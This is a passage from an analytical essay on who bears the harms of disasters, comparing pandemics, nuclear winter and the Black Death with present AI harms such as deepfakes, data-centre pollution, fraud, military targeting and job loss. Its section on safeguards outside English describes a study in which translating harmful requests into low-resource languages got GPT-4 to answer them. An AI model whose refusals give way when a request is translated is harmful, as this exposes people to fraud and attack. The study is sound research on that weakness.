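Death counts and damage totals leave out what happens to survivors. *Unbreakable* (Hallegatte and colleagues, 2017), a World Bank report on 117 countries, tries to measure this. Its measure, socioeconomic resilience, is the value of the assets a disaster destroys divided by the resulting loss of wellbeing, both in dollars. If a country's resilience is 50%, each dollar of destroyed assets reduces wellbeing as much as a two-dollar cut in the population's spending, shared fairly.

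A household that loses a workshop loses the income from it. Savings, insurance, government support or money from relatives may replace some of that income, and the household has to cut its spending by the rest. A cut does more harm to people who were already spending little, because they give up food or medicine where others might give up a holiday.

Suppose one household spends $2,000 a year and another spends $18,000, and a storm cuts each one's spending that year by $1,000. Suppose also that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of spending, so that losing half your spending hurts equally whether you start rich or poor. Each household's loss of wellbeing is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its spending before the storm to its spending after. Multiplying this by the average household's spending, $10,000, converts it into dollars.

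| | Poorer household | Richer household | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending before the storm | $2,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Loss of wellbeing | $6,930 | $570 | $7,500 |
| Loss if the richer household pays the poorer one $800 | $200 | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| Loss of wellbeing after the payment | $1,050 | $1,050 | $2,100 |

If a storm destroys $1,000 belonging to each of two households, one that spends $2,000 and one that spends $18,000, the loss hurts the poorer household about twelve times as much. Resilience is the value destroyed divided by the loss of well-being, expressed in dollars. Here it is $2,000 divided by $7,500, or 27%. If the richer household pays the poorer one $800, each loses a tenth of its spending and resilience rises to 95%, although the storm has destroyed just as much.

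The Bank's own model is more elaborate and includes losses during the years of rebuilding. Average resilience was 62%, ranging from about a quarter in the least resilient country to 81% in Denmark. The poorest fifth suffered only 11% of the asset losses but 47% of the wellbeing losses. These results depend on how much less a dollar is assumed to matter to richer people, which is partly a moral judgement, and the measure leaves out deaths. But they explain how Texas can lose thirty times as much property as Myanmar without losing thirty times as much wellbeing.

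Evidence from disasters suggests that recovery depends on the surrounding country as well as the household. Carter and colleagues (2007) found that better-off rural households in Honduras had at least partly rebuilt their assets within three years of Hurricane Mitch in 1998, while the poorest felt the effects for longer. New Orleans was one of America's poorer cities when Hurricane Katrina flooded it in 2005. Deryugina, Kawano and Levitt (2018) followed its residents through their tax returns and found that within a few years their average incomes had recovered and overtaken those of people in similar cities that the storm had missed. Many residents had moved to places such as Houston and found work there, which was possible because most of the country was undamaged.

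## Who dies in pandemics and who would die in a nuclear winter

In March 2020 Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, and the singer Madonna both called the new coronavirus "the great equalizer". *A Framework for Improving Policy Priorities in Managing COVID-19 Challenges* similarly describes a virus that "spares no one", though it also notes that Malawi had 25 critical care beds for 19 million people. COVID-19 could infect almost anybody, as an AI-designed virus might, so it is a good test of whether a danger to everyone harms everyone equally.

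Within rich countries, COVID-19 did not kill people equally. After adjusting for age, Black Americans were dying of it at 3.6 times the rate of White Americans during 2020, and Hispanic Americans at 3.2 times, according to *Association of Social and Economic Inequality With Coronavirus Disease 2019 Incidence*. The adjustment is necessary because White Americans are older on average and the disease was far deadlier for old people. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) estimates that in New York City's first wave the disease killed 0.06% of infected people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% of those over 75.

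*Socioeconomic inequalities and COVID-19*, a review, describes a study that followed the health records of 17 million adults in England. Black people were 2.17 times as likely to die as White people of the same age and sex, and 1.71 times as likely after researchers also allowed for deprivation and existing illness. Jobs may account for part of the remaining gap. Platt and Warwick (2020), in *COVID‐19 and Ethnic Inequalities in England and Wales*, suggest that some minority groups' work brought them into more contact with the virus. Lockdown also cost some groups more, since Bangladeshi and Pakistani men were especially likely to work in trades that it closed.

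*Prerequisite for COVID-19 Prediction* cites studies from Sweden and Belgium that found people with lower incomes were more likely to die, and one from Mexico that found the same for low-wage workers. But the first wave in the Chinese city of Shenzhen was more likely to reach wealthier neighbourhoods, so the people a new virus reaches first may not be the ones it harms most.

### Why poor countries seemed to escape

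Garenne and Stiegler (2024) point out in *Covid-19 demography in France and South Africa* that African countries reported 12.8 times fewer COVID-19 deaths per head than European ones. Taken at face value, that would be strong evidence against the view that the risks fall mainly on the disadvantaged.

Many of the deaths are missing from the records. Official registers in sub-Saharan Africa have never captured more than 8.7% of deaths, according to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal years. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* puts the worldwide figure for 2020 and 2021 at 14.8 million, compared with the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths that governments had reported. The correction for Africa may be proportionally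 much larger. *The impact of COVID-19 on all-cause mortality and life expectancy* compares about 150,000 reported deaths with an estimate of over 2.1 million, although critics think the group behind that estimate overcounted.

Age also distorts the comparison. About 26% of French people are 60 or over, against 9% of South Africans. Garenne and Stiegler calculate that, with the same death rate at each age, France would have had 4.2 times fewer deaths if its population were as young as South Africa's. The table uses their figures to make the two corrections in turn.

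| Deaths per million people, 2020–2022 | France | South Africa | South Africa relative to France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As reported | 2,430 | 1,750 | 0.7 |
| After correcting for missing deaths | 2,490 | 5,860 | 2.4 |
| If France had South Africa's age structure | 590 | 5,860 | 10 |

South Africa's death rate was more than twice France's, and about ten times as high for people of similar age, although France looks worse hit in the official counts. The tenfold figure is rough because it assumes the age pattern from two years of the pandemic held for all three. It reflects both a higher chance of catching the virus and a higher chance of dying from it.

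*Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues, 2022) estimates how likely infected people were to die by comparing deaths with antibody surveys, which show how many people have had the virus. An infected 20-year-old in a developing country was 2.7 times as likely to die as one in a rich country, and an infected 60-year-old was twice as likely, but the difference was small at 80. Across all ages, about 0.5% of infected people in developing countries died, much the same as in rich countries, because worse medical care roughly cancelled out the benefit of a younger population.

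That benefit should have been large. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) used only age, sex and existing illness to predict that COVID-19 would kill 0.11% of infected people in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific.

Old people in poorer countries also found it harder to avoid infection. *Differential COVID-19 infection rates in children, adults, and elderly* compares 38 national surveys, and only surveys from rich countries found strong evidence that the elderly were substantially protected. Levin and colleagues note how hard it is to isolate a grandparent in a slum or a three-generation household. They cite a survey in Mumbai that found infection about four times as common in slums as in other neighbourhoods.

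Some poor places fared much better than others in the COVID-19 pandemic. Burial records from Lusaka, Zambia's capital, suggest that its first wave was far worse than those in Europe and the Americas after adjusting for the city's young population, according to *Using mortuary and burial data to place COVID-19 in Lusaka, Zambia*. But *Impact of COVID-19 on mortality in coastal Kenya* finds that one district had much lower excess mortality than most rich countries, even though most adults there had probably caught the virus. Researchers track deaths directly in that district, so poor national death registration can't explain the result.

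Adjusting for age matters much less when countries have similar age structures. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, ranked 32 countries with good weekly records and found that the adjustment barely changed their order. Richer countries generally had fewer excess deaths, but the advantage levelled off among the richest, and the United States did poorly for its wealth. Crude rates were highest in middle-income countries, as with the dirtiest air. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* gives 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 150 in upper-middle-income ones and 133 in lower-middle-income ones.

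### The queue for vaccines

Rich countries vaccinated 75% to 80% of their people within a year of the first approvals, while low-income countries reached fewer than 10%, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*. Garenne and Stiegler's figures suggest that this gap affected survival. Until November 2021, COVID-19 killed 13 of every 1,000 infected people in France and about 7 in South Africa, as one might expect given France's older population. Afterwards it killed 1.4 in France and 3.2 in South Africa. By then 78% of people in France had received a vaccine, compared with only 19% in South Africa. The milder Omicron variant arrived at about the same time, which helps explain why the death rate fell in both countries, but not why France's rate fell below South Africa's.

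*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, based on official death counts. It also estimates that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021.

The timing of vaccine doses mattered as well as their number. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models 20 poorer countries and finds that vaccinating as fast as rich countries did would have prevented 54% to 94% of deaths, depending on the country. Receiving the same small number of doses, but as early as rich countries received theirs, would have prevented 6% to 50%. Such models assume that clinics could have used the doses on arrival, which some would have struggled to do.

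*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* estimates that sharing more vaccines would have substantially reduced deaths in poorer countries and only slightly increased them in some donor countries, provided that donors promptly vaccinated their most vulnerable people. But people in donor countries would have had to live with restrictions for longer.

### Influenza in 1918

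The influenza of 1918 came closer than COVID-19 to exposing everyone. According to *The influenza of 1918* (Humphreys, 2018), it reached the most isolated communities on Earth and infected nearly everyone alive. Death rates were still extremely unequal. Denmark lost about 0.2% of its population, while one Indian province lost up to 8%, according to *The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo*. *The evolution of pandemic influenza* (Chandra and Kassens-Noor, 2014) reports between 10 and 20 million deaths in India as a whole, out of a world total usually put at 20 to 50 million.

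In 2006, Christopher Murray and colleagues tried to explain the differences using death registers from the 1918 pandemic. Mortality varied more than 30-fold between countries, and income per person accounted for a large part of the variation. They calculated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. In *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson questioned this extrapolation. It implied that rich countries would lose only a third as many people as in 1918, which he thought might be too optimistic. Nobody knew how such a virus would affect people with HIV, either.

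The old death registers are also unreliable. Estimates from Japanese records had put deaths below 1% of the population. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts instead and got about 3.7%, or 2 million people, so Japan no longer looked like an exception in Asia. Errors of this kind are unlikely to explain the large recorded gap between Denmark and India, because poor record-keeping usually hides deaths in poorer places.

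Death rates didn't depend only on income, though. In Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's control, influenza killed about a fifth of the population after a ship landed sick passengers. American Samoa, which was nearby and hardly richer, kept ships out and recorded no deaths.

### The Black Death and the survivors' wages

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed at least a third of the population, rich and poor. English records suggest that about 27% of the great landholders died in the first outbreak, compared with around 45% of parish priests and 40% or more of the tenants on many manors. Landholders had better houses and could leave for other estates, but this gave them only limited protection. Measured by the ratio of death rates, the plague was more equal than COVID-19 in the United States, partly because it was so deadly. If 27% of the rich die, 97% of the poor would have to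 die for their death rate to be 3.6 times as high.

The economic historian Guido Alfani has used Italian tax records to trace the distribution of wealth after the Black Death. The richest tenth of the population lost 15% to 20% of all wealth and did not fully regain it until the 17th century. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Walter Scheidel lists plague with mass warfare, revolution and state collapse among the few things that have ever greatly reduced inequality.

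A disease that kills the poor first can still leave surviving workers better off and landlords worse off, because it kills workers but leaves the land intact. Suppose a village's harvest depends equally on land and labour, so that it grows with the square root of the number of workers, and that workers receive half of it. If plague kills 40 of 100 workers, the harvest falls by about 23%, but the workers' half is now shared among 60 people, so each gets about 29% more than before. The landlords' half shrinks by about 23%, and they have to compete for labour.

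The powerful could prevent this. In 1351 Parliament tried to hold English wages at their old level and mostly failed, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later tied peasants to the land. Alfani found no comparable levelling after the plague of 1630, although it killed about a third of northern Italy's people. By then rich families had inheritance rules that kept their estates intact. Where wages did rise, only the labourers who survived benefited.

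### Starvation after a nuclear war

A nuclear winter has never happened, so all the evidence comes from models. Bombs dropped on cities would start firestorms that send soot into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would warm the soot and lift it above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and it would spread around the world. Less light would reach the ground, and temperatures and harvests would fall for about a decade. In The Conversation's *Even a limited nuclear war would starve millions of people*, the modellers explain that the smallest war they consider would cut food production by 7%, almost double the largest recorded fall.

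In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues published the main estimates of deaths in a nuclear winter. They assume that countries stop exporting food, that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and that stored food runs out in the first year. In their model of 6.7 billion people, each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing.

| Soot, million tonnes | War | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of the world's people without food |
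| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 47 | India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

In every case hunger kills far more people than the bombs do, and most of those who starve live in countries that took no part in the war. Who starves depends heavily on latitude, because the cold does the most damage to crops far from the equator. The next table compares the food available in the second year with that in 2010, under the same assumptions.

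| Soot, million tonnes | United States | Russia | France | India | World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | +71% | +25% | +59% | −1% | +14% |
| 27 | −33% | −81% | +28% | +3% | −17% |
| 47 | −79% | −89% | +11% | −18% | −37% |
| 150 | −99% | −99% | −99% | −65% | −77% |

Wealth helps a lot in the smallest war. Americans feed so much grain to animals, and export so much, that they could have more to eat than before the war. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the United States would lose most of its food, while India would lose less than a fifth. India's position is worse than the table suggests, because Indians have less food to spare and India is one of the countries at war. The figures leave out bombed roads, fallout and fuel shortages. A halt in trade would also badly hurt countries in Africa and the Middle East that import much of their food, even if their own harvests held up.

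Many of these deaths would come from how people divided the food. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people starve in the model, but the same harvests could keep everyone alive if people ate all the grain grown for livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, which nobody expects. The model assumes ideal rationing within each country, so it doesn't show how rich and poor citizens would fare, though in real famines people with money usually eat first.

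After the largest war, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people, but Australia and New Zealand would do much better. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries as possible refuges, and also picked out Iceland and two poor countries, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Poor people in Vanuatu might therefore outlive rich people in the United States, except for those who had already bought a house in New Zealand and could still get there. New Zealand would have difficulties too, because it imports much of its fuel and machinery, and refugees might arrive in large numbers.

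A rich country's industry might also protect it by making food without sunlight, for example from bacteria fed on natural gas. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States could expand such production if it had no crops, fish or imports, a more extreme case than a nuclear winter would probably cause. A country without a large chemical industry would not have this option. Xia's group left these foods out because they doubted that anyone could produce enough by the second year.

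The largest uncertainty is how high the soot would rise. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause lasting cooling. Xia and colleagues point to recent forest fires in Canada and Australia, whose smoke rose high into the atmosphere and stayed there for months. If Los Alamos is right about small wars, the first rows of the table greatly overstate the famine. Other effects are minor compared with famine. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) projects more than 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer in some scenarios, many of them in Russia, the United States and China.

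The forum critic who said that privilege would not help much in a full-scale nuclear war was mostly right about people in the northern countries. But the models do not support Beck's picture of rich and poor destroyed alike everywhere, because a person's country could matter more than their wealth.

### An engineered virus or a failed power grid

If somebody used AI to design a virus, many of the inequalities of COVID-19 would probably return. People in crowded homes would catch it more easily, and rich countries would try to buy the first vaccines. AI might speed up vaccine design, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and governments would still decide who got them first.

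Having younger populations might not protect poorer countries in a future pandemic as it did during COVID-19. COVID-19 mostly spared the young, but the 1918 influenza killed huge numbers of people in their twenties and thirties, and someone designing a pandemic could deliberately choose a virus that did the same. The twofold gap in fatality rates that Levin and colleagues found between poorer and richer countries also could not persist if a disease killed 60% of the infected in rich countries, because twice that rate would exceed 100%. Rich households could isolate in 2020 because other people kept delivering food and running the power stations. Fewer of those people would turn up for work if the virus killed half of those who caught it, so isolating would protect households only until their supplies ran out.

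A cyberattack that disabled power, ports and payments in many countries would stop trade, as a nuclear winter would, and places that import their food would run short within weeks. But it would not block sunlight. Crops could still grow at any latitude where farmers had seed, water and enough fuel, so a cold climate would not be the main danger.

The rise in wages after the Black Death is the least likely of these patterns to recur. Landlords raised pay because they needed workers for the harvest. If AI systems could do that work, employers would have no reason to compete for the surviving workers, and a disaster that killed mostly poor people could leave the remaining poor with no more bargaining power than before.

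## Who has borne the harms of AI so far

AI has already harmed people directly. On 1 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts come from every region of the world. The panel writes that AI risks are "unevenly distributed across populations and countries", and that many present harms fall disproportionately on people who were already disadvantaged.

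### The evidence behind the UN panel's claim

Both statements come from the panel's summary, which has no references, and the chapters behind it support them unevenly. In one passage, the panel calls the global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because of its limited resilience. The source given is *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024), a dataset of stereotypes about people from different places. The dataset can help developers check whether a language model repeats prejudices, but it doesn't measure how well a country copes with fraud or cyberattacks. In another passage, the panel blames reliance on foreign software, limited resilience and missing local data. It cites an article on "AI colonialism", one on AI's water use and a report on mineral supplies. These sources are more relevant to the harms of producing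 AI than to who suffers from its misuse.

The panel's references don't establish the claim, but it could still be true. A country with few cybersecurity specialists probably recovers more slowly from an attack.

The United Nations panel has better evidence about particular groups. It cites the American Civil Liberties Union's record of at least 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition, nearly all of them Black. Fourteen known cases are too few to estimate a rate, but chance is unlikely to explain why nearly all were Black, even though US police arrest Black people more often in general. The panel also acknowledges that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Harms in poorer countries may therefore be larger than documented, but the lack of research there makes that hard to prove.

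### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. Home Security Heroes, an American company, examined 95,820 deepfake videos for its *2023 State of Deepfakes* and found that 99% of the people shown in the pornographic ones were women and about 94% worked in entertainment. In this sample, the typical victim is a well-known singer or actress, probably richer than most viewers.

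The method overrepresents famous victims because it counts videos on public sites, where people search for celebrities. It misses images shared privately, such as a picture that a boy makes of a classmate and sends to his friends. Surveys of children find many more cases of that kind. The United Nations panel cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. In some of those countries, about one child in 25 was affected within a year. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about one in 17 said somebody had made such an image of them.

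The two surveys used different questions and covered different age groups, so they can't show where the problem is worse. But they suggest that living in a rich country offers teenagers little protection. Sex and age seem to affect who becomes a target much more than income does.

Money and fame make more difference after a fake pornographic image has spread than before. When fake pornographic images of Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024, the company temporarily blocked searches for her name. A schoolgirl can't expect that, and she may have to keep sharing a classroom with the people who saw the picture. Little is known about how much worse this is for girls in poor countries than for girls in rich ones, because the surveys mostly count incidents.

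### Safeguards that weaken outside English

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but they do much of this training in English and a few other widely used languages. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one translation for 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English.

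GPT-4 is far behind today's models, so the 79% is out of date. But the United Nations panel reported in 2026 that models still give unsafe answers more readily in such languages than in English, and that the gap in general performance isn't closing. It gives examples from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and described a patient's intravenous antibiotics as insecticides. Researchers found these errors in tests, not in records of patients who came to harm.

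People who depend on a neglected language are the obvious victims, because they get worse answers to medical questions and worse responses in a crisis. Most of them are also poor, although Scots Gaelic speakers are an exception. Weak safeguards in these languages can also hurt people who don't speak them. A fraudster in London can translate a request into Zulu, translate the answer back into English and use it on somebody in Leeds. Of all the present harms, this comes closest to Beck's boomerang, because neglecting one group can expose anybody to attack.

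### Pollution from data centres

Data centres pollute the air mainly through the power stations that supply them and their backup diesel generators. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Unpaid Toll*, estimated these emissions for the United States, then used a government model of how pollution spreads to work out the health damage in each county. They projected that this damage could cost more than $20 billion a year by 2030. The burden per household was about 200 times as high in the worst-hit communities as in the least affected, and it fell more heavily on poorer places.

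The figure of 200 compares the most and least affected counties, so it would be large even if pollution had nothing to do with income. A household downwind of a coal plant in Ohio will always breathe far more of its smoke than one in Oregon. The average gap between rich and poor households must be much smaller.

The evidence on race is more local. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in south-west Memphis, near the mostly Black neighbourhood of Boxtown, and powered it partly with gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 turbines running without air permits, and the county issued permits for 15 in July 2025. Brief tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but critics objected that the tests left out ozone. The site fits the history of putting polluters where residents have little power, but nobody has yet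 shown how much illness it has caused.

Nationally, the racial pattern of harm may depend on which fuel generates the power. Tessum and colleagues found that coal power was one of the few sources of fine particles that affected White Americans substantially more than average. A data centre that keeps an old coal plant running could therefore do most of its damage in White, low-income counties.

Most of this pollution is also in rich countries. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Poorer countries are more involved at other stages, such as mining minerals for chips and handling discarded equipment. The panel calls for more research on the whole supply chain because its full effects are poorly understood.

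### Fraud and cyberattacks

Thieves who use AI tend to target people and organisations that have something to steal. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its model Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. That November it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

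Older people appear often in accounts of AI fraud, such as calls that imitate a grandchild's voice. Americans over 60 reported losing about $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. That was 29% of all reported losses, only slightly more than their share of the population. They also tend to have more savings than younger people, which explains part of the difference. Nobody knows how much of the $4.9 billion was lost to crimes that involved AI.

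Measuring losses in dollars, whether from AI or a flood, obscures the harm to people who suffer most from losing a small sum. The United Nations panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that safeguards built around English-speaking users may miss because it uses mobile-money accounts and a local language. A market trader who loses $80 to it may have no money to buy stock the next morning. Her loss might never appear in any statistics, whereas newspapers around the world reported Arup's.

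A cyberattack can also hurt people the attacker isn't targeting. If criminals lock a hospital's records for ransom, its patients wait for treatment, though richer ones may be able to go elsewhere. Small hospitals are probably easier to attack, particularly while developers limit their strongest defensive tools to selected organisations.

### AI-assisted targeting in war

The UN panel's mandate excludes military AI, so its account of unequal harm omits the use of AI that puts the most lives at risk. The evidence on military AI comes from journalists and officials rather than studies.

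In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds checking a name. If those figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

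The most disputed case comes from the US and Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, a system that Palantir supplies to the US military, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

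Palantir denies there is any evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

If the cause was an outdated record of the building's use, human planners using it might have made the same mistake. AI could still have contributed by raising the number of strikes. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half, which leaves less time to notice an outdated record, even with many teams working in parallel. Outsiders can't tell how much the software was to blame until the Pentagon publishes what it knows.

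The victims in Gaza and Minab were disadvantaged in that they lived within reach of a far stronger military and had no defence against it, though they weren't necessarily poorer than their neighbours. Bombing victims were disadvantaged in this way long before AI. No independent count compares civilian deaths in strikes planned with and without AI, so the record can't show whether AI has made war more or less dangerous for civilians.

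### Jobs that AI could do

Of these harms, job loss fits least well with the view that AI mainly harms the disadvantaged. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries but 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones.

Researchers estimate an occupation's exposure to AI by dividing it into tasks. Experts or language models rate how far AI could do each task, and the researchers add up the scores. A payroll clerk, who works at a computer all day, scores higher than a tea picker. When AI can do only some of the tasks in a job, it is more likely to assist the worker than replace them. Such jobs are nearly as common in poorer countries as in rich ones.

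The World Bank warns that these exposure scores show what AI could do, not what employers use it for. The scores also assume that the tasks in a job stay the same, depend on somebody's judgement, and leave out new kinds of work. Exposure differed only threefold between high-income and low-income countries, but ChatGPT use differed 36-fold. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 0.7% in low-income countries. Use has grown a lot since then, and the method behind these figures overcounts people with several devices, who are mostly in rich countries.

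### Who has actually lost work

Hiring has so far followed the same pattern as exposure. A study of online job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025, reported by the World Bank, found that advertisements for the jobs AI could most easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release. Elsewhere the fall was small enough to be due to chance. Advertisements are a rough measure because they record hiring rather than dismissals and miss the many people in poorer countries who find work by word of mouth.

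AI has already affected some workers in poorer countries. In South Asia, monthly advertisements for the white-collar jobs AI can most easily replace fell by about 20%, and multinational companies slowed their hiring more than local firms did. In China, the losses were greatest in entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and jobs for highly educated people, especially in the richer cities. These workers are better off than most people in their countries, but many families in poorer countries enter the middle class through such jobs, so losing them could matter more than one would expect from their number.

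Researchers have studied young workers more closely than any other group, and the results differ by country. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used American payroll records and found a relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, which the United Nations panel puts at roughly 15%. In August 2026 the same economists estimated that employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

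*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of workers in Denmark to official records and found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages, but its data end before AI agents became common. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, though total employment had not visibly fallen. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy could explain part of the decline elsewhere.

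Call centres are a better test of how AI affects poorer countries, because rich countries have moved so much of this work abroad. Revelio Labs, which tracks employment, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the people who left call-centre jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

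Yet Philippine contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association, as reported by The Straits Times. Companies may be replacing expensive staff at home first and sending some of the remaining work abroad. The World Bank found mixed evidence on outsourcing. One large freelance platform reported that work sent to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, but other studies have found an increase or no measurable change.

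### What happens after a job is gone

A worker's prospects after losing a job depend heavily on where they live. According to the World Bank, three out of four people in low-income countries would get no benefits. The table uses this figure and the Bank's exposure figures to compare two imaginary countries, one rich and one poor. It assumes that employers cut a tenth of the exposed jobs in each, and that a fifth of workers in the rich country would get no benefits.

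| Out of 10,000 workers | Rich country | Poor country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In jobs that AI could automate | 1,420 | 450 |
| Lose their jobs | 142 | 45 |
| Lose their jobs and get no benefits | 28 | 34 |

The rich country loses three times as many jobs, but more people in the poor country end up with neither work nor support. However, if employers in the poor country automate half as fast, which is likely while so few of them use AI, only 17 people there end up with neither. The 4.5% exposure figure also includes middle-income countries, whose workers are more exposed than those in the poorest countries.

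Poorer countries also have more trouble benefiting from AI. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* describes a study of 135 countries by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. Dawn reports that in developing countries, the people whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, so they may be replaced fairly soon. The people AI could help often lack a reliable connection. In sub-Saharan Africa, more than two-thirds of rural schools have no dependable internet access, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

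Access to AI alone may not be enough. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while weaker ones did worse, partly because their owners followed generic advice that didn't suit them. On the World Bank's most optimistic projection, AI raises yearly growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing countries would still grow faster, but they would catch up much more slowly. It is debatable whether this is a harm, since both groups would grow faster on average than without AI. The Bank also warns that AI could increase inequality within countries.

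### Present harms as a guide to a catastrophe

The harms differ in who suffers most and in how much researchers know about them.

| Harm | Worst hit, on present evidence | Main gap in the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual deepfakes | Women and girls, rich and poor | How victims fare afterwards |
| Weak safeguards | Speakers of neglected languages | Actual injuries, as opposed to failed tests |
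| Data-centre pollution | Some low-income American communities | National figures by race, effects of mining and waste |
| Fraud and cyberattacks | People and organisations with money | AI's share of the losses, small losses in poor countries |
| Targeting in war | Civilians facing a far stronger military | Deaths that AI caused or prevented |
| Job loss | Young office workers, mainly in rich countries | Informal work, later incomes |

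Who is harmed depends a lot on what the person or company causing the harm wants. Police, armies and companies choosing where to build can impose dangers on people who have no means of refusing them, so those harms tend to fall on the disadvantaged. Thieves want money and employers want to save on salaries, so fraud and automation often reach better-off people first. Disadvantaged people probably recover less well from nearly all of these harms, but researchers have measured recovery the least.

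The record is most useful for predicting larger versions of the same harms. If AI made fraud or attacks on hospitals ten times as common, the victims would probably resemble today's. The record is much less useful for predicting who would be harmed by an engineered virus, which could infect people whether or not they had savings to steal, or by an AI system that nobody controls. Apart from the wartime cases, the recorded harms happened while courts, banks and hospitals were working, so, like the argument from history, they are a poor guide to a disaster in which those institutions stop working.

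Today's pattern could also reverse without any catastrophe. Farm and factory workers look safe in the exposure figures because current AI is much better at office work than at physical work. The World Bank expects that more capable robots would make cheap labour less of an advantage, which could prevent some poorer countries from developing through factory exports as they hope to. Job losses would then spread to manual workers in those countries, most of whom have no unemployment benefits.

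## Whether an equal risk of death is a fairer one

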